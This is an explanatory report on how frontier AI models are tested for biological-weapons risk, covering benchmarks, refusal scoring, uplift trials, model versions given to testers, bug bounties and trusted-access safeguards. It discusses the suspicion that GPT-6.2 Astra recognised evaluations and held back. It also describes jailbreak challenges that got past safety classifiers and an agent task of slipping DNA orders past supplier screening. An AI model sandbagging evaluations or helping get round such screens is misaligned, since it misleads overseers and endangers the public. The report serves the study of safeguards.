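In a companion test on DNA, the model starts from a random sequence of 3,000 letters and has to change it so that a given transcription factor, a protein that helps switch genes on or off, will bind to it strongly. The test uses 11 of these proteins, with 50 prompts for each. OpenAI compares the model with Ledidi, a free design program, and set a win rate of 80% as the threshold for significant capability. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did not come close to that threshold. Other AI models score the designs by predicting how well they would bind, so a design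 could score well by exploiting an error in the predictor. OpenAI used a second predictor where it had one, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

OpenAI's later *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists neither of these two molecular tests. It instead has tests on the protein shell of AAV, a virus used to deliver gene therapies; the human signalling protein SHP2; how coronaviruses enter cells; and how phages (viruses that infect bacteria) evolve alongside the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. The coronavirus test is much closer than the general binding test to a trait that matters in a pandemic. AAV and SHP2, by contrast, are familiar subjects in drug research.

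Recognising a good protein is also easier than inventing one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that designed new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets. Redesigned antibodies still bound to their targets, which is a weaker result than binding more tightly. Specialised biological tools helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the laboratory results don't show what the language model could have done alone. They are still more direct evidence of design ability than a test in which the model picks from existing candidates.

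### Multi-step agent tasks

An agent task gives the model software, time and a goal, and the tester marks what it produces. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) uses three such tasks. In one, the agent designs DNA fragments that a scientist could order and join into a longer sequence. In another, it writes a program that has a laboratory robot join DNA fragments. The third tests whether the agent can get an order past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. A program marks each result against fixed criteria, such as whether the robot would transfer the right volumes.

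The comparison group were biologists with a PhD or similar industry experience and at least two years' Python programming experience. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished and could not use AI. Their mean scores were 0.33 on fragment design, 0.20 on the robot task and 0.22 on the screening task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task, while the models did worst on the screening task, for which no published method exists.

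The experts scored low partly because the tasks require both biology and programming. Some made mistakes in biology and others in programming logic, and in a real laboratory two colleagues might have divided the work. The comparison is more useful for estimating how much one person could do alone with an agent, which is a reasonable concern, than for estimating what a team could do.

Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, using an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave the model photographs of the robot's deck and the instructions for a commercial kit, then ran its programs. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model did worse in simulation, apparently because it often failed to check its own work there, whereas the laboratory assistant sent back error messages until the program ran. A simulated score can therefore understate what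 a model can do with a little human help.

Other agent tasks are closer to ordinary research. In ReproBAIT, an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the papers that describe it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, so its best copy outperformed the original. An April 2026 assessment by SecureBio included another test, ABLE, in which an agent uses biological tools to design proteins. SecureBio found the model strong on agent tasks but considered those results less conclusive than the ones from question sets.

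Some of the newest tests have no agreed pass mark. Turner quotes the GPT-6.2 system card on one of them, a simulated laboratory exercise run by Sequitur Research, for which OpenAI has not decided what result would be worrying. The exercise gave the model work that would take several weeks: modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms, operating the instruments, recovering from mistakes and interpreting the data. The model worked without human guidance once a run had begun. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so the results are more informative about that kind of laboratory than about a makeshift one in a garage.

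The two in-house tests in that system card, EUREKA-Bench and Bio-Probe, measure judgement about research more than the ability to carry it out. On EUREKA-Bench, OpenAI scores the accuracy of a model's new prediction method separately from its novelty, because a method can have one without the other. Bio-Probe tests forecasting skill, which a drug company would greatly value because drug companies spend much of their money on ideas that fail. The same skill could help an attacker avoid some failed experiments, but neither test measures whether it would.

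### How refusals change a score

A test result can depend on how testers count refusals, as the GPT-Rosalind-6 scores showed. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and refuses the other 20. Its score is 60% if testers count refusals as wrong, 75% if they exclude them (60 out of 80), and 80% if they count them as right.

The 60% describes how much help a user would get from that version of the model. The other two figures estimate how well it could do if it didn't refuse. That score would lie somewhere between 60% and 80%, depending on how many of the 20 refused questions it could have answered correctly. The 75% assumes that it would have done as well on those as on the rest, but it tends to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than average. The 80% counts every refusal as right, so it is the highest score the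 model could have reached.

The more a model refuses, the less the middle figure means. The second row below shows an extreme case.

| Right, wrong, refused | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals dropped | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 20 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 10, 0, 90 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

In ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues exclude refusals from the scores, so Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on fragment design although it refused more than half of the attempts. On the screening task, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time, so the finding that all the models beat the median expert can't apply to those three on that task. Liu and colleagues mark results with high refusal rates as low-confidence, but headlines saying that AI beats experts are likely to omit this warning.

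SecureBio's figure of 61% on the VCT also leaves out refusals, so it measures only how often that variant of GPT-6.2 Astra was right when it answered. A customer using the public version with all its protections might get much less help. Testing a model without safeguards avoids most of the problem with refusals.

### Expert red-teaming

All the tests so far have questions or goals fixed in advance. An expert red-teamer can follow up a surprising answer or change the subject.

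OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether they could obtain sensitive, non-public information about biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra. They worked in a secure setting with a version of the model that had no safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge who was looking for ideas. According to the passage Turner reproduces, the experts found the model weak at this because it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

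The finding is reassuring, but only for a narrow case. Two experts can cover only a small part of the subject, and OpenAI can't publish the details without creating a risk, so outsiders have to rely on the conclusion. There was also no comparison group. Most importantly, the experts deliberately prompted the model as a non-specialist would. A trained virologist who knew what to ask might get much further, and OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns experts developing novel threats.

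Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra gave conflicting results about whether it had improved. According to thezvi, it did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High level and slightly better overall on the tests for Critical. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains in some areas and losses in others. The OpenAI system card lists "additional informational assessments" separately from the tests for the two thresholds, so conflicting results like these need not affect the rating.

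thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, whether or not it did so deliberately. There is some basis for this, because OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was under evaluation than it had seen in GPT-6 Astra. A simpler explanation is that the tests measure different skills and that small declines are partly noise. The published scores can't settle the matter. If thezvi is right, though, every score in this section from a recent model could be too low, including those from tests with no refusals at all.

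### Human uplift trials

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised uplift trial run by the research group Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that modelled the recovery of a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

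These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate.

Hong and colleagues therefore also combined results from the individual tasks, which many more people completed. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success, left it unchanged, or more than doubled it. The trial gives good reason to doubt that models from mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't show that the models didn't help.

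Many readers took the result as evidence that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examines that explanation using the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It looks closely at one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a collection, decide how to join them, and then join them by hand. The first two steps require no manual skill, so a language model ought to help with them.

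Of the 77 people with AI, 56 requested the right pieces, but according to the notebooks, many participants had also requested other pieces and used those instead. Only 33 used the right pieces in their final attempt, and four of those chose the wrong method of joining them. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them made the right product. The original analysis counted everyone who had requested the right pieces, so most of the 56 appeared to have failed in the lab work.

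The success rate at the manual step could therefore be as high as 41%, instead of the 21% calculated from the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues say "could be" because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and those who chose badly might have failed anyway. The figure isn't an estimate of uplift, because it covers only the group with AI. But it does show that bad advice was part of the problem. Lack of laboratory skill was another part, since more than half of those with a workable plan still failed.

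This matters for predictions because better models give less bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could show more uplift. That seems likely for the choice of DNA, but it is uncertain how many more people would finish the whole sequence until somebody repeats the trial with newer models.

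Novices seem to gain much more from language models when the work is done on a computer. In a trial that Zhang and colleagues also published in February 2026, novices attempted a range of biology tasks that were relevant to biosecurity and required no laboratory work. Those with language models were roughly four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have.

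### Why high scores and a weak laboratory result can both be right

GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 61% on the VCT, came out more than a year after the models that novices used in the laboratory trial, so its score can't contradict the trial's findings. But the older models already did well on biology benchmarks, and the difference in dates only partly explains the contrast between the two results.

A benchmark question already contains the right information, whereas the novices had to notice what had gone wrong, describe it, judge the reply and act on it. An error at any step could make a good answer useless. The chance of success also falls quickly over a long sequence of tasks. Someone with a 40% chance of completing each of three tasks has only about a 6% chance of completing all three, which is close to what both groups achieved.

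Another difference is that the VCT compares a model with experts, while the trial compares novices who have a model with novices who have the internet and eight weeks to use it. If novices can eventually find the same advice online, a model that knows far more than an expert may save them time without changing whether the experiment works. A trial that counts only completed tasks would not measure most of that benefit.

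A trained drug researcher can already do the bench work, knows which details to give the model and is more likely than a novice to spot a bad answer, so the obstacles that held the novices back should matter less to her. A benchmark score may therefore be a better guide than a trial with novices to how much a model would help her, or a malicious scientist with the same training. None of the trials described here tested this directly, because their participants were novices.

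## Who tests the model, and which version they are given

OpenAI supplied SecureBio with a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had its classifiers switched off, only for testing. That version scored 61% on the virology test, but a drug company that buys access to the model gets a different one. Testers may receive a model with all, some or none of its protections, and a result from one version can be badly misleading about another.

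### What each version can show

OpenAI protects its models with two layers: refusals by the model itself and classifiers that run outside it. For a test, the developer can remove only the classifiers or both layers. Evaluators call a version with neither layer "railfree" or "helpful-only".

| Version | Protections still active | Question it can answer | Who might meet it outside a test |
|---|---|---|---|
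| Railfree | None | What could someone do with the model if every protection failed? | A thief who stole the model and removed its refusals |
| Classifiers off | The model's own refusals | What does the model decline without outside help? | A vetted customer whom the developer exempts from the classifiers, or an attacker who gets past them |
| Full production | Refusals and classifiers | What would an ordinary customer get? | Anyone with an account |

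A tester needs the railfree version to find out how well a model could improve an antibody, because refusals can hide that skill. SecureBio's biologists questioned a railfree variant of GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although it still needed a person's judgement. This is the opinion of a few specialists, not the result of a controlled trial, but it concerns trained users, whom the novice trials left out. Only a test of the production version can show whether the product will answer an antibody researcher's question.

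A result also depends on which tools the tester lets the model use. Infobae reported that on 30 October 2026 OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published score on SecureBio's World-Class Biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the model could search the web during the original run and the models it was compared with could not. The correction is small, but some of the original score came from web search.

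Unguarded versions are also risky to hand out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have found work at one of its vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer. To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything people typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

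This is fairly reassuring, though a malicious contractor would have been hardest to spot among the red-teamers, because their job was to ask dangerous questions. By subtraction, 378 of the flagged red-teaming transcripts came from outside Anthropic's own teams, and staff read fewer than one in ten of them.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release. One variant was railfree, one had its biological classifiers turned off, and others had full production safeguards. SecureBio had narrower access in April, when it tested two versions of GPT-5.5 for about a week. OpenAI had turned off biological filtering on both for the whole period, as SecureBio noted at the time, so that assessment could not measure what the filters stopped.

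SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October. The most important finding concerned the agent test about DNA orders mentioned earlier, which is built around one hazardous task. With the classifiers off, the early variant refused 2.1% of requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same condition.

A refusal count doesn't fully describe how the model responded. In some cases it replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio accepted that this could reduce direct risk, but pointed out that the help might still transfer to a harmful case. A tester who checked only whether the final output contained anything dangerous might have passed those answers.

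The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the same task, compared with 72.8% for the railfree GPT-6 Astra. The two models therefore hardly differed in ability, and the problem was almost entirely the refusals.

OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. The new variant with its classifiers off refused every request in the test. Throughout the assessment, the classifiers blocked every request to the production versions. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

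Testing only the production version would not have revealed the fault. Suppose a tester sends that version 100 of these requests in October and another 100 in November. The classifiers block all 200, so the tester reports a perfect result both times, even though the model behind the classifiers has gone from almost never refusing to always refusing.

If an attacker finds a trick that gets ten of the requests past the classifiers, the November model refuses all ten, while the October model probably helps with nine or ten. The real difference could be smaller, because a trick that works on the classifiers may also work on the November model. But if a model hardly ever refuses, the developer is relying on the classifiers alone.

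A developer may also switch the classifiers off on purpose. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes customers whom the company exempts from its real-time classifiers after checking their legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. These customers, which might well include pharmaceutical laboratories, get a product that resembles the version with classifiers off. SecureBio gives jailbreaks and this kind of trusted access as its two reasons for wanting the model to refuse by itself.

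Testing a model without guardrails would also have missed the fault, because such a model isn't supposed to refuse anything. Only a test of the version between the two extremes could have revealed it.

SecureBio confirmed the fix on the same benchmark that had exposed the problem, so the result shows that OpenAI fixed the model's responses to those requests, but not necessarily to all similar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a reason for caution. Its launch candidate had refused the same hazardous task outright with the classifiers off. After the model's limited release in June, SecureBio ran BioTIER, a broader test of whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and answers harmless ones. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

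OpenAI did report wider changes to GPT-6.2. In a passage that thezvi quotes from the system card, the company says it adjusted the refusal boundaries after seeing the model become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't connect this decline to SecureBio's finding there, so the two problems may be separate.

### The review of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 had much less outside involvement in biology, as far as the company has disclosed. Anthropic concluded before release that the model did not reach CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Independent reviewers who read the published evidence agreed that this was probably right. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so that question was not in dispute.

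Their main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk and had given no indication that it was working towards one. It had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine other risks, including the risk of the model acting autonomously. Anthropic may have commissioned work on chemical and biological risk that it didn't publish, but readers of the system card can't give it credit for that.

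The reviewers thought outside checking was particularly important here because the CB-2 decision depended heavily on human judgement. Experts questioned the model and assessed its ideas, strategic judgement and technical advice. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusually strict or generous grader could noticeably affect the result.

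The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. People had up to two or three hours to analyse and design RNA sequences, while the model had two hours of computing with its tools and an allowance of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and the human experts' time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Prices are a crude way to compare a scientist with a program, but the reviewers reasonably asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger allowance. If the score stops rising, the original allowance was probably sufficient.

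The reviewers had only public evidence, which limits how much their agreement is worth. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its published results, but they could not rerun a test or try a different version. They would have had no way to notice a fault in Mythos 5.1 like the one SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Outsiders had also helped develop Anthropic's biological tests. SecureBio helped develop several of the automated tests used to assess the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, hugobowne's summary of material on that model. These included long virology tasks that SecureBio wrote with the consultancy Deloitte and the research company Signature Science. Outside specialists are likely to write better questions than the company's own staff could alone. But if the developer runs the test, it still chooses the version of the model, the prompts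 and the number of attempts.

An outside review does not have to involve running the model. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for a review of one part of its February 2026 risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR's public *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

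For biology, the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 want at least a third party to see all the non-public data behind the decision, question Anthropic and publish a conclusion. They cite SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as describing how this could work. Such a review would be cheaper than a new round of testing and would reveal few dangerous details outside a small group. It could catch weak reasoning, but it would probably miss a fault that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

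### Red-teaming the safeguards, and bug bounties

Red-teamers can also attack safeguards that no customer uses. The 2025 safeguards report describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight, each spending an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic emphasised that these were earlier classifiers, not the ones it deployed. It warned that the deployed ones might be easier to defeat because they were smaller and meant to block fewer legitimate requests.

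The challenge is even less direct evidence about biology, because all eight questions were about chemistry. Anthropic acknowledged that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others.

Anthropic also compared the answers that participants extracted with those of a model with no safeguards. On seven of the eight questions, the extracted answers were less complete on average. This suggests that getting past the classifiers may make the answers somewhat worse. But participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed, so part of the difference may exist because they stopped at that point.

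A bug bounty avoids testing outdated safeguards by inviting people to attack the system in use. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, here meaning methods that work on most questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calculated that someone who earned the top payment for 50 hours' work would make $520 an hour. OpenAI has a $50,000 programme in which vetted applicants try to break its biological safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times.

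Paying for universal methods makes sense if the likely attacker is a novice who needs weeks of guidance, as Anthropic mainly assumed. A trained scientist might need only one or two answers, and a narrow trick would be enough to get them. Anthropic admitted that its protection was weaker against threats that require only a little help.

Both programmes, as described, reward people for getting dangerous help out of the model. A toxicologist who finds that the classifiers block her ordinary work has also found an error, but neither description would cover it. A bounty hunter would also have been unlikely to notice the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, because the classifiers would have hidden it from anyone who hadn't already got past them.

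### Government testers and the UK laboratory

Governments could in principle test what private evaluators can't, because they have access to classified knowledge about weapons. When the UK renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it included chemical and biological weapons among the institute's concerns. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

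OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) names the UK institute and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as partners. The company had also worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on how AI might be used in wet labs. OpenAI describes these partnerships briefly, without specifying which model versions the UK institute or CAISI received, or whether they received them before release.

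The UK institute's published work on OpenAI's recent models is easier to find outside biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the institute as an external evaluator of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. For GPT-6.2, thezvi mentions the institute under cybersecurity, but the external biology testers he lists are SecureBio, Sequitur Research and the two pandemic experts. Its absence from that list is only weak evidence that it did no biological testing, because an agency may well share sensitive results with a company without publishing them. Still, the public evidence from external biology testing of GPT-6.2 comes mainly from private groups.

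The institute is about to get more money. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reported an extra 120 million in October 2026 and called it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models. (The article prints euros, but its other figures match sums that the government gave in pounds.)

The same announcement created a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the government's description, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will first work on detecting new biological threats sooner and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. This initial work does not include testing chatbots. The Hindustan Times reports another aim, ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological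 weapon. That would fit the lab's broad mission of preventing biological threats, but the government did not list it among the initial tasks.

The companies' support is mostly in kind. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* describes OpenAI's £100 million as credits for its models and computing infrastructure. Anthropic is contributing up to the same amount in model credits, model access and technical support. This support is useful to a lab that wants to apply AI to vaccines, and the lab will be an independent non-profit. But if it later assessed the safety of its backers' models, it would be examining companies that had provided up to two-thirds of its initial resources, at face value.

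### Standards for outside assessments

Independence is an issue for private evaluators too, since they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It discloses which assessments were paid for, refuses funding that depends on the results, and doesn't let developers control its research. For each evaluation, it also states which configurations it had access to and whether it considers that access inadequate, so readers can find out whether a reassuring result came from the model, its classifiers or both.

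For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods. SecureBio's full report includes its own review of the assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. This is more useful than a general promise of transparency because outsiders can compare the review with the standard, but it isn't an audit by someone else.

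Even a well-conducted assessment does not establish how good a safeguard has to be. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), developers have committed to validating their safeguards as well as building them. Yet *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether the safeguards work, compare them between models or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. When SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, it could compare that figure with those of other models, but it had no common standard for how many refusals would be enough.

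## Models sold for drug research: what is advertised, tested and restricted

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-science research, rarely refuses its customers' biology questions. Outside testers usually get access to such a model only by special arrangement. When OpenAI released version 5.5 in June 2026, it also ran no classifier that could block answers in real time, and relied mainly on choosing its customers carefully. OpenAI reported its tests of the model's usefulness and its tests of the model's danger in the same system card, so readers can compare the skills each set covers.

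### What OpenAI advertises

A new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from the discovery of a target (the molecule in the body, often a protein, that the drug acts on) to approval in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), which announced the first version in April, presents the model as a way to speed up the early stages. Scientists can use it to review the literature, generate hypotheses, interpret genetic sequences and plan experiments. Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific were among the first customers.

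Two of the April results are relevant to safety as well as sales. In the first, OpenAI worked with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. The model had to predict how well unpublished RNA sequences would work, then design its own. OpenAI compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on design. Using the best of ten overstates the model's performance, because a scientist wouldn't know in advance which submission to trust, but this matters less if a laboratory can test all ten.

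The other result comes from LABBench2, the set of biology research tasks. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, a general model, on six of eleven tasks. It improved most on questions about molecular cloning, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and copy them inside living cells. The model had to design the DNA and the enzyme reagents for the whole procedure.

In June, OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* gave scores for version 5.5 on tests the company had designed. On MedChemBench, which covers medicinal chemistry, the model scored 27.5%, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, the general model that OpenAI had trained further to make it. On GeneBench, where an agent analyses genomic data from start to finish, the scores were 21.6% and 20.4%. The gain was larger, from 55.8% to 63.2%, on LabWorkBench, which tests whether a model can predict how a change to a real laboratory protocol will affect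 the outcome.

### Which skills also appear in the risk tests

OpenAI says in the system card that it keeps the two sets of tests apart because the first measures how well the model does the work it was built for, while the second measures "related but distinct" capabilities, which the company compares with its thresholds for severe harm. The table matches each advertised skill with the closest risk test in the card.

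| Skill | How OpenAI advertises it | Closest risk test for version 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory troubleshooting | LabWorkBench | ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench |
| Protein analysis and engineering | A listed use, with tests of protein structure and the effects of mutations | Picking out the protein that binds to a target |
| DNA and RNA design | Dyno's RNA tasks and the cloning questions | Designing DNA that a given protein will bind |
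| Analysis of genomic data | GeneBench | None |
| Potency, absorption and synthesis of drug molecules | Parts of MedChemBench | None |
| Toxicity prediction | Part of MedChemBench | None |
| Virology | No separate test | Virology troubleshooting questions |
| Knowledge about creating biological threats | Not advertised | Biorisk knowledge questions |
| Scaling up production of a drug | Not advertised | None by name |

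The advertised and safety-tested skills match most closely in laboratory troubleshooting. LabWorkBench and TroubleshootingBench both use protocols from working scientists and test whether a model can tell how a change or mistake in the procedure affects the result. The main difference is that OpenAI presents a higher score on LabWorkBench as a reason to buy the model and treats a higher score on TroubleshootingBench as a reason for caution.

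The overlap is just as clear for biological sequences. In the June card, OpenAI justifies its protein-binding test by saying that offensive capabilities probably require "expert sequence-to-function knowledge", meaning the ability to tell from a sequence what a molecule will do. Two months earlier, it had advertised the model's performance on an RNA test of that ability. The two statements are consistent because the skill is useful for both research and weapons. The advertised results are therefore also evidence of how much of this skill the model has. Anthropic also uses the analysis and design of RNA sequences as evidence about weapons risk, in the automated test that the outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 criticised.

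The June card also has no separate risk test for cloning, which OpenAI's April announcement singled out as the most notable improvement. Yet novices in Active Site's laboratory trial often made mistakes when choosing which pieces of DNA to join. If GPT-Rosalind is much better than earlier models at designing cloning procedures, it might have given those novices better advice, though that might not have helped more of them complete the laboratory work.

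Some of the omissions are easier to defend. In OpenAI's demonstration of genomic analysis, a scientist examines tumour DNA from blood samples, finds a recurring mutation and looks up drugs that act on it, which is of little use to an attacker. The ability to plan a long analysis and correct it along the way could transfer to harmful work, but the same is true of a model that analyses sales figures, and a company can't treat every such task as a biological risk test.

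Virology and biorisk knowledge appear only as risks. OpenAI says it did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or on the creation of biological threats. The model did worse on tests of those subjects than GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the general model that runs with roughly ten times the computing budget. The restricted model was therefore not OpenAI's most knowledgeable on the most dangerous subjects, and its main distinguishing risk was that it was more likely to answer.

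The advertised set-up also differs from the tested one. OpenAI offers scientists a free plugin that connects its models to more than 50 databases and biology tools, and recommends using GPT-Rosalind with the plugin. In the protein-binding test the model had a computer and a browser, but the card mentions no risk test with the plugin. Adding the plugin might make little difference, since an agent with a browser can already reach many public databases. Still, the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation to evaluate models and biological tools together applies well to a product that OpenAI promotes for use with such tools.

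### Toxicity prediction

Many promising molecules fail as drugs because they harm the liver, the heart or another organ. A chemist who can predict this early can drop the bad candidates before anyone spends money on them. OpenAI includes toxicity in MedChemBench for that reason, but it publishes only an overall score of 27.5%, so readers cannot tell whether the result on toxicity was strong or very weak.

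None of the six risk tests for version 5.5 measures toxicity prediction. All six are about biology, although their section is titled "Biological and Chemical", because OpenAI decided to test biology first and treat the results as indicators for chemistry too. That approach seems reasonable for general laboratory skill but less so for toxicity prediction, because a model's success in choosing between five proteins is poor evidence of whether it can tell a poisonous small molecule from a harmless one.

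OpenAI changed the risk tests for the next version, but it isn't clear that the changes close this gap. Its October addendum on GPT-Rosalind-6 lists eight biological tests, four carried over from version 5.5 and four new. None has toxicity in its title. The closest candidate may be EUREKA-Bench, in the later GPT-6.2 card. In the passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI says the benchmark's tasks include predicting "molecular properties". Toxicity is one such property, so the benchmark may well cover it, but OpenAI doesn't specify this in the passage.

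*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the drug-discovery program that Chan and colleagues refer to as having produced toxic candidates. A small pharmaceutical company normally used the program to look for treatments. As an exercise, the company's scientists used it to look for toxic molecules instead, to find out how much harm their technology could do. They did not make any of the molecules, and they published the result as a warning.

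The exercise did not show how many of the listed molecules would have been as toxic as predicted, or how many anyone could have produced. It is more useful for showing access programmes the limits of vetting customers. The people who ran it worked at a real company with a legitimate purpose and long experience of drug research, so they are the kind of customer a trusted access programme would approve. Checking the company would not have revealed how its staff planned to use the program.

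OpenAI has some good reasons not to put toxicity first. Pannu and colleagues give pandemics priority, pointing out that a toxin doesn't spread from person to person. The 2022 program was a specialised tool that worked without a large language model, so a chatbot that predicts toxicity may add little to what a chemist already has. Turning a predicted poison into a weapon would also take much more work.

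MedChemBench also covers retrosynthesis, in which a chemist starts from a desired molecule and works back to a way of making it. Drug researchers need both skills, and having them in one model is convenient. It is also part of the reason to test, because safety testers worry that a model may help with several steps that previously required different tools and training. Testing each skill separately would not measure this.

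OpenAI could check its assumption with little extra work. It already has the toxicity questions, and in its DNA test it compared the model with a free design program. If GPT-Rosalind were no better than free software at predicting toxicity, the company would have evidence for leaving the skill out of its risk assessment. OpenAI tests toxicity prediction as a selling point, but no published result so far treats it as a risk.

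### How OpenAI protects version 5.5

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology queries and describes trusted access as the primary safeguard. It also trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. The model can do both as long as malicious requests are recognizable. This training doesn't help with the kind of question that began the development of captopril, because someone seeking a medicine and someone seeking a poison would ask it in the same way.

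Before granting access, OpenAI checks that an applicant has a legitimate mission and a credible use for the model, governs its research properly and can control who uses it. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. Approved customers must have controls against misuse by insiders and limit the model to staff who need it.

OpenAI then monitors customers' activity using automated classifiers, account-level or organisation-level indicators, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. These classifiers flag activity for later review but do not block answers. How much OpenAI can examine depends on how the customer has set up the model. Drug companies usually want to keep their unpublished molecules secret, so the customers with the most valuable research may be the least willing to let OpenAI read it.

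Monitoring a known customer has an advantage over monitoring the public because OpenAI knows what work it approved and can judge a question against it. A classifier given only the question can't do this. If a vaccine company asks how to keep a virus growing, that fits its stated purpose, but the same question from a company that makes blood-pressure tablets is a reason to look more closely.

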